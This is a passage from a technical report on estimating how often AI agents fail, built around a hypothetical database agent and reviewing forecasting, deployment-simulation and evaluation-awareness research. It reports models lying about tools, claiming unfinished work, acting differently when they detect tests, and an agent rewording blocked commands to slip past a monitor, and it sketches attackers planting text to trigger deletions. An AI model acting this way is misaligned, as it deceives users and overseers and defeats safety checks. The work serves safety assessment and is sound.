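4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity.
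5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the company with the database agent tests 1,000 tickets and finds that 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million for a destructive command, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the company assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

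| Rarity of the ticket | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% | Extrapolated |

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. They justify this choice informally, arguing that picking the worst of n queries resembles optimising over n steps, and that the training loss of language models is known to follow a similar power law.

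In the fault tree, P(A) is the chance of failure on a random ticket, so it equals the average elicitation probability over all tickets. If the line in the example describes every ticket, that average is about 1.3 in a million, or roughly one destructive command a year without the monitor. About 92% of the average comes from tickets rarer than 1 in 1,000, and 63% from tickets rarer than 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on the extrapolated part of the line.

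### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model without safety training write 100,000 queries. They drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

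The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries determine the shape of the tail. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
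| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row is the closest to what a fault tree needs, and an error of 1.3 is a factor of 20.

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is surprisingly large when most forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. An analyst with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

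The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Safety estimates should err high rather than low, but about a third of these forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

Most of these results are probabilities of a proxy for the real event. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They did not count the same instructions worded differently. For the database agent, the equivalent would be the probability of one exact DELETE command, even though hundreds of other commands would do as much damage.

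A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. Each test sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts for the worst query had an average error of only 0.17. When no query in the evaluation set had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one in the deployment set did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three-quarters of cases. However, 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 500, so this experiment covered only failures that were already fairly common.

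Angell and colleagues tried to avoid the stand-in by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They estimated it for 7,725 paraphrased requests, then used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the 70% group was only 2.3 times as large as the 30% group, and paraphrases of the same request could fall in both. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the estimates for individual queries than for long extrapolation.

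One of Jones and colleagues' experiments is closer to event A, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave each assistant multiple-choice questions with one power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average error for the worst system prompt was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Answering a multiple-choice question is still very different from running a command, and Jones and colleagues warn that behaviour on open-ended prompts might differ.

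### Where the line goes wrong

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when this assumption holds.

Some of the error is unavoidable noise, because the line depends on only ten scores. In the worked example, −ln p shrank by a third at each step. If the true reduction were 25%, the elicitation probability at 1 in 100,000 would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%, and if the reduction were 40%, it would be 3.6%.

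The forecasts also tend to be too high, because the fitted scores rise too quickly with rarity. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of about 1 in 1,000, but on a logarithmic scale the query with that score is rarer than this on average. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst query only a third of the time, when an unbiased method would do so about half the time. Other ways of assigning rarities can remove the bias but not the noise.

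The true tail may also be curved. If the scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line predicts, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. A bend further out is hard to detect from ten scores at one end of the data.

The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests missed. Suppose 1 ticket in 5,000 asks the agent to undo an earlier migration, and the agent handles these tickets very badly. A random sample of 1,000 tickets has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a year's million tickets would include about 200. If the sample contains none, the fitted line describes only the other tickets, and a better fitting method would not help.

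Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts that WildChat's moderation data marked as toxic. They forecast the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They tried eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. The typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size.

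Those factors make the method look somewhat worse than it is. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the lines to only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as in Jones and colleagues' smallest evaluation set, and reported each model's worst result across deployment sizes. In a separate analysis, they forecast five other measures from 5,000 WildChat prompts, and the average forecast was too high for four of them.

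More data did not reliably improve the forecasts. For a measure based on harmful words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. In each case the deployment set was ten times the size of the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores have a maximum that the extrapolated line exceeds, though their further checks did not confirm this. An analyst therefore can't assume that these forecasts will overestimate the risk, even for a single behaviour.

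They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, measure the error in the line's forecast, and train the model to reduce that error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left the models producing mostly asterisks. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

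This approach requires access to the model's weights and large numbers of scored tasks, and Schwarzer and Niekum have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score does not reflect.

The company could check a forecast without retraining anything by fitting the line to 1,000 tickets, scoring another 100,000 and comparing the results with the forecast. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, so going from 1,000 tickets to a year's million tickets is about as far as their evidence reaches. Measuring elicitation probabilities as low as 1 in a million is a greater obstacle. Running each ticket millions of times is too expensive, and the cheaper sampling methods require a level of access to the model that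 most customers lack.

### From short tasks to long ones

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail, so a failure probability estimated from five-minute tickets may not apply to a day-long database migration. The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

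Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for these data. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has already got. If t is the length of the task and T₅₀ the 50% horizon, then:

success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the exponential law that reliability engineers use for hardware, with a failure rate λ of 0.69/T₅₀. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon (T₅₀) of 59 minutes, or about 0.7 failures per hour. These hours are the time a person would take to do the task, so the agent's running time can't be used in the formula.

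The constant failure rate would follow if a task were a chain of many small steps and a failure at any step made the whole task fail. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. An agent should reach 80% success on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% on tasks about 1/69 as long. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks roughly tenfold.

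For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's figure was 15 minutes. The prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's first estimates, in late 2025, were 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%.

Neither pair is a clean test of the formula, because METR does not measure the two horizons separately. It fits a log-logistic curve (S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis) to a model's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both horizons from it. Comparing the formula with either pair therefore partly means comparing two assumed curve shapes. Ord fitted his exponential curve to the underlying success rates of six agents and found that it matched them about as well overall as METR's did, though he made no formal statistical comparison.

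### A failure rate that falls during the task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. Agents therefore do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than they would at a constant failure rate, but worse on shorter ones. Fault tree analysts usually need high success rates, which agents reach only on the shorter tasks, so assuming a constant rate would lead analysts to underestimate the probability of failure.

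Hamilton also found that METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's horizon at 99% success is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The table shows what the three curves imply for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. The log-logistic column assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

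| Success rate required | Constant rate | Log-logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4.3 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 99.9% | 26 seconds | 18 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

On a five-minute ticket, this agent would fail 1.1%, 1.6% or 5.8% of the time, depending on the curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. At the success rates that matter for data loss, far above 99.9%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

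Even a k of 0.6 gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, still well above METR's estimate of 27. Ord had expected the model to have a lower k, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord said he was puzzled and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

A falling failure rate can also be an artefact of averaging over tasks of different difficulty, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 1 per hour. About 36% of tasks fail in the first hour, but only 25% of the remaining tasks fail in the second, because most of those are easy tasks. The company could check for this by fitting a separate curve to each class of ticket.

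The cause matters when the company uses short tickets to predict long ones. If P(A) is 1 in 10,000 on five-minute tickets and the rate is constant, it should be 10 in 10,000 on fifty-minute tickets of the same kind. With a k of 0.6, it would be only 4 in 10,000. An analyst who took k from METR's mixture of tasks might therefore underestimate the risk of a long bulk change.

METR also measures a different failure from A. An agent that gives up halfway has failed METR's task without destroying anything. An agent that completes the task but deletes unrelated files on the way could pass a test that checks only the final result. METR's failure rate is therefore neither an estimate of P(A) nor an upper bound on it. To use the method for A, the company would have to record destructive commands on tickets of many lengths and fit its own curve. Nobody appears to have shown that destructive commands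 follow any of the three shapes.

### From a few attempts to many

Extrapolating to more tickets is safe if each ticket is an independent draw from the operational profile. The chance of k tickets without a failure is then (1 − P)ᵏ, where P is the average failure probability per ticket, even if some kinds of ticket fail more often than others.

The spread does matter when the same demand comes up repeatedly, as with a standard form or a nightly job. Researchers who test agents use two measures for this. Milletarì and Kundu define pass@k as the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k succeed. A high pass@k is useful when a person can pick the best of several answers. For an agent with access to a live database, pass^k is the relevant measure, because one bad attempt can lose data.

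A 1% failure rate in single runs could mean that the agent fails 1% of the time on every ticket or that it always fails on 1% of tickets. If a ticket recurs 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second.

Running each ticket twice helps less than one might expect. Here are two invented populations of tickets:

| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
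| Make-up | 2% of tickets fail half the time; the rest never fail | 0.5% of tickets always fail; the rest fail 0.5% of the time |
| Both of two runs fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Exactly one of two runs fails | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| At least one of 100 runs fails | 2% | 40% |

Two runs per ticket would give the same results in both populations, even with unlimited tickets, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 2% in one and 40% in the other. These two populations are the extremes, so the two-run results show only that the chance lies somewhere in that range.

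More runs per ticket narrow the range. With n runs on each of many tickets, the analyst can estimate pass^k for any k up to n. For larger k, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of failure probabilities across tickets, and cannot fully check that assumption against the data. Pass@k has the same problem, and Milletarì and Kundu cite work by Dewasurendra on the limits of extrapolating it beyond the number of attempts sampled.

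This affects M in the database agent's tree. The earlier 3% figure for three attempts assumed that the monitor has an independent 1% chance of missing a destructive command on each attempt. If the monitor always misses the same 1% of commands and the agent repeats a blocked command unchanged, the chance stays at 1%. If the agent rewords the command after each refusal, the chance may exceed 3%, because the agent can learn what the monitor blocks. The company can avoid extrapolating here by letting the agent make all three attempts in the test and counting how often at least one gets through.

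## Why test estimates change in ordinary deployment

An estimate of P(A) that is accurate in testing can be wrong in deployment, even if nobody attacks the agent. Customers may send a different mix of tickets, and the live tools may behave differently from the test ones. The agent may also act differently when it recognises a test. After release, the developer may replace the model, or the company may rewrite the prompt.

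### A changed mix of tasks

Suppose an agent fails on 0.01% of routine tasks and on 10% of the tasks in one rare class. If the rare class makes up 1% of the work, the overall failure probability is:

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.11%

If the rare class grows to 5% of the work, it becomes:

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.51%

The agent now fails 4.6 times as often, although it is no worse at either kind of task. A company that checked only routine tasks would see no change in the failure rate.

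For the database agent, this could happen if a software fault created thousands of duplicate accounts and customers began asking for bulk corrections. If the company has measured each class separately, it can reweight its results with the new shares, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends. If the test produced no failures, the company has none to reweight and has to recalculate the upper bound instead.

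### Bounds that allow for a different mix

The usual zero-failure formula assumes that each class of demand is as common in the tests as in operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) solves the problem that arises when this assumption is false, for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. At the Sizewell B power station in England, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on such a system to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

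To remove that assumption, they start with a clean test in which class i received nᵢ tests. In operation, the class makes up a share pᵢ of demands and has an unknown failure probability qᵢ. A set of values for the qᵢ is consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, if it gives at least a 5% chance of no failures. Bishop and Povyakalo look for the consistent set with the highest overall failure probability, Σ pᵢ × qᵢ. A slightly looser condition makes the problem easy to solve:

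Σ nᵢ × qᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05), which is about 3

The worst case puts all the failures in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of operation. The upper bound is then:

bound = 3 × (the largest pᵢ/nᵢ)

If the tests match operation, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests divided among five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If demands in use have the same mix as the tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.10%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, their formula gives a bound of 5.1%, while an exact calculation gives 4.0%. By their formula, the 3,000 tests then support about the same bound as 59 tests drawn from the new mix. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.21% for the same case, which understates the exact bound nearly twentyfold.

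Adding tests of rare classes is a precaution that takes fairly little extra work. To allow for a ten-point increase in the rarest class, the testers need 300 more tests of it (10% of 3,000). A ten-point increase in any single class could then raise the bound to at most 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 50% more tests in total, would keep the bound at 0.10%.

The database agent's 3,000 clean tests included 150 bulk changes, which were 5% of tickets. If the company wants to allow for bulk changes doubling to 10% of tickets while lookups decline, its bound on P(A) rises from 0.10% to 0.20%. Another 150 clean tests of bulk changes would bring the bound back to 0.10%.

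This method accounts for changes in how often each class occurs, but not for changes within a class. If customers start wording their bulk requests differently, q for that class may change and the old tests may no longer apply. A class with no tests could fail every time, so its whole share counts towards the bound. Untested requests to undo a migration, at the earlier rate of 1 ticket in 5,000, would add 0.02 percentage points to the bound.

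This only helps if the company notices that the mix has changed. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a system that monitors the operational profile and updates the risk bound as the profile changes. Testers can then add tests until the bound returns to its earlier level, run a fixed number of tests to keep lowering it, or combine the two. For the database agent, the company could start by counting the tickets in each class every month.

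### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Few developers publish forecasts of failure rates and then check them against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for several OpenAI models. Their method, Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
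2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Choose a fixed grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files. Twenty categories of misbehaviour and three new releases gave 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates.

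OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among categories of disallowed content whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing evaluation, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in 7 of 13.

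In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. The simulation's correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would reflect that.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this simple baseline, and the results did not support it. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore better than the baseline at detecting large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

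The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Assisting or praising extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
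| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, and no overestimate was off by more than a factor of 1.5. An analyst who used these forecasts in a fault tree would therefore be more likely to badly understate a risk than to badly overstate it.

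The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These forecasts did not have a statistically significant advantage over the existing evaluation (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final comparison with the existing evaluation slightly favours the simulation (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections that the team made after seeing the outcomes.

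To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and prefixes then matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They separately measured the effect of changes in users' conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old and new prefixes in the same environment.

The unrealistic test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating test replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since corrected. For chat models released a few months apart, an unrealistic test setup was a bigger problem than a changed mix of conversations. The researchers caution that this may not hold when a new model has substantially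 different abilities or tools.

Another weakness of the study is that OpenAI's researchers tested OpenAI's models with graders that were also OpenAI models. They used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all failures would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, and the two could match even though both were too low. The graders had passed earlier validation, but the close match in rates is not further evidence that they are accurate.

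Replay also requires an earlier deployment. Before the database agent's first release, the company would have only tickets that its staff had handled. These would supply realistic opening messages, but not the commands and database responses that an agent sees halfway through a task. The method also regenerates only one reply, while the agent could make its mistake at any of 20 commands. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so even with a long history, replay could not directly confirm a failure probability of 1 in 10 million.

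### Simulated tools

To replay an agent's work, testers also need something to respond to its commands. They cannot safely connect an untested agent to live systems, because it could cause the damage they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

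The simulator worked much better when it had four kinds of extra information:

- the original session, including the results of its commands;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a searchable collection of earlier commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when it had all four kinds. A score of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones.

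These results are encouraging, but the simulator and the model judging it were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's mistakes. Replaying the same model's sessions is also the easiest case. If a new model takes a very different route through a task, the simulator can reuse fewer results from the original session.

Another advantage of recorded sessions is that they include tool failures. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Suppose the live database times out on 2% of tickets, and the agent issues a destructive command on 0.5% of those tickets but only 0.005% of the others. P(A) is then about 0.015%. Tests on a database that never timed out would give 0.005%, about a third of the true value.

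The company could avoid much of this simulation by testing on a copy of its database. It would still need to reproduce time-outs, locked tables and interrupted commands about as often as they occur in the live system.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Testers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with recent private data. When they compared two models, tests using WildChat correctly predicted which would do better 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

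Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in estimates of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

WildChat was much less useful for the failures that matter most in agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

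They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out a shared preference.

### Whether models behave differently in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses the term only to mean how much a model's outputs respond to signs of an evaluation.

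Current models can often identify tests when asked to. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Replay avoids most of these signs because its prompts come from real users.

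Models also mention being tested without being asked. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of published findings, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

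A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In every model, the probe distinguished evaluation prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers expressed no awareness of being tested, and the probe's score was a poor predictor of which answers did. The evaluation prompts also differed from the real ones in topic and style, which could explain some of the probe's success, although the researchers built the probe from matched pairs of prompts to limit this.

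A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a fault tree only if it changes the failure rate, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tested. An analyst who relied on results from prompts with the note would underestimate the bias in ordinary use.

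Signs of a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports what happened when models were told that safety researchers were about to review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

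Whether a test overstates or understates the failure rate in deployment may depend on what the model takes the test to be for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety-test requests. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it described the request as a test of its abilities than when it described it as a test of its limits. To check whether the description caused the difference, they inserted one description or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that a model may carry out a harmful task because it seems hypothetical, or refuse it because it looks like a safety test.

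Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) report the main null result. They added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of eight open models on four benchmarks, which had small or close to zero effects on the models' answers. When models made such statements on their own, their behaviour differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. Heidari and colleagues cite this paper alongside others whose titles report that awareness of being tested makes models score as safer.

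These findings may be compatible. Knecht and colleagues changed what a model wrote in its reasoning, possibly after it had settled on an answer, whereas the larger effects mostly came from changes to the prompt. Telling a model it is being evaluated is also a stronger signal than most real tests give, and the model may treat it as a hint about how to behave. The experiments show that signs of a test can change failure rates by tens of percentage points, but they don't show how much an ordinary test changes them.

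The database agent's results would be weaker evidence if the agent could recognise tests. Suppose it recognised 90% of the 3,000 test tickets as tests and was always careful on those. Only the other 300 would provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on P(A) would rise from 0.10% to 1.0%. If it recognised every test, the absence of failures would provide no bound. Testing could also overestimate P(A) if the agent issued destructive commands because it believed that the database was fake.

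Removing the signs of a test is difficult because testers may not know which ones matter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined how often Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned testing during simulated agent work. The rate varied between activities and between the reasons given for the work, but AISI found no clear trend.

The company could instead measure how sensitive its agent is to evaluation cues by running the same tickets with and without a line saying that the session is not an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that this wording nearly eliminated test-related behaviour in a model built to show it. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be under evaluation, so that statement does not rule out a test.

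P(A) is too small for this comparison, so the company would again need to use a milder event, such as out-of-scope commands. If these occur on 1 ticket in 1,000 in one version and 1 in 2,000 in the other, the company would need about 47,000 independent tickets in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten cents a run, the 94,000 runs would cost about $9,400. Finding no difference would be reassuring about out-of-scope commands, but the agent might still be more careful with destructive commands in tests than in deployment.

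### Updates to the model or the prompt

OpenAI's records of real conversations show how much failure rates can change from one model to the next. The number of hateful replies per 100,000 was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. An analyst can't assume that a newer model has a lower probability for every basic event, even if it is more capable overall.

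Williams and colleagues also found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. The cause of the variation is unclear, because OpenAI was adjusting its system prompts during those weeks and users' conversations may have changed too. Whatever the cause, a rate used in a fault tree may be wrong a month after it was measured.

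For a company that rents its model, how it configures its agent may matter more than the developer's updates. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which looks at agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than the firm's configuration. It also notes that developers' evaluations specify tasks precisely, while an employee may describe the job in a single sentence. The company should therefore repeat its tests after rewriting the prompt, using tickets as vague as those customers send.

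Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem because they update the software during road testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that the usual calculations assume a constant failure rate, but updates can change that rate. A serious failure might also force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete. The researchers fitted models of changing reliability to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars. They compared each model's past forecasts with what happened and used the errors to correct later forecasts.

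The company could do the same with out-of-scope commands, which are common enough to count after every update. However, a falling rate would not prove that the agent was becoming safer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues give the same warning about drivers taking over less often, since drivers may pay less attention as the car improves.

An update to the agent can also change P(M), even if the monitor stays the same. As they note for cars, a safety system's chance of success depends on the situations the learned system creates. Suppose an update halves P(A) from 10 to 5 in 100,000, but the remaining destructive commands look more like legitimate work, so P(M) rises from 3% to 9%. The probability that the agent destroys data unprompted then rises from 3 to 4.5 in a million. If the company retested only the agent, it would conclude that this risk had halved.

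## Failure probabilities when someone is attacking the agent

The methods so far estimate how often an agent fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. They start from a distribution of inputs, which suits event A. In the tree's other branch, an attacker chooses the input by planting text for the agent to read.

### Why an attacked input has no fixed distribution

In the formula Σ P(x) × F(x), an input that always makes the agent fail adds very little if it is rare enough. Suppose a particular wording always makes the agent delete a table, and would turn up by chance in one ticket in a billion. It adds 10⁻⁹ to P(A), which the company can ignore. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every ticket and make the agent fail every time.

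An attacker's search for an input that works can be short. Angell and colleagues needed only 25 paraphrases of one request to find a version that often drew a harmful answer. To estimate P(A), an analyst would weight that version by how often real users write it. That weighting would be a mistake when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker will use whichever version works.

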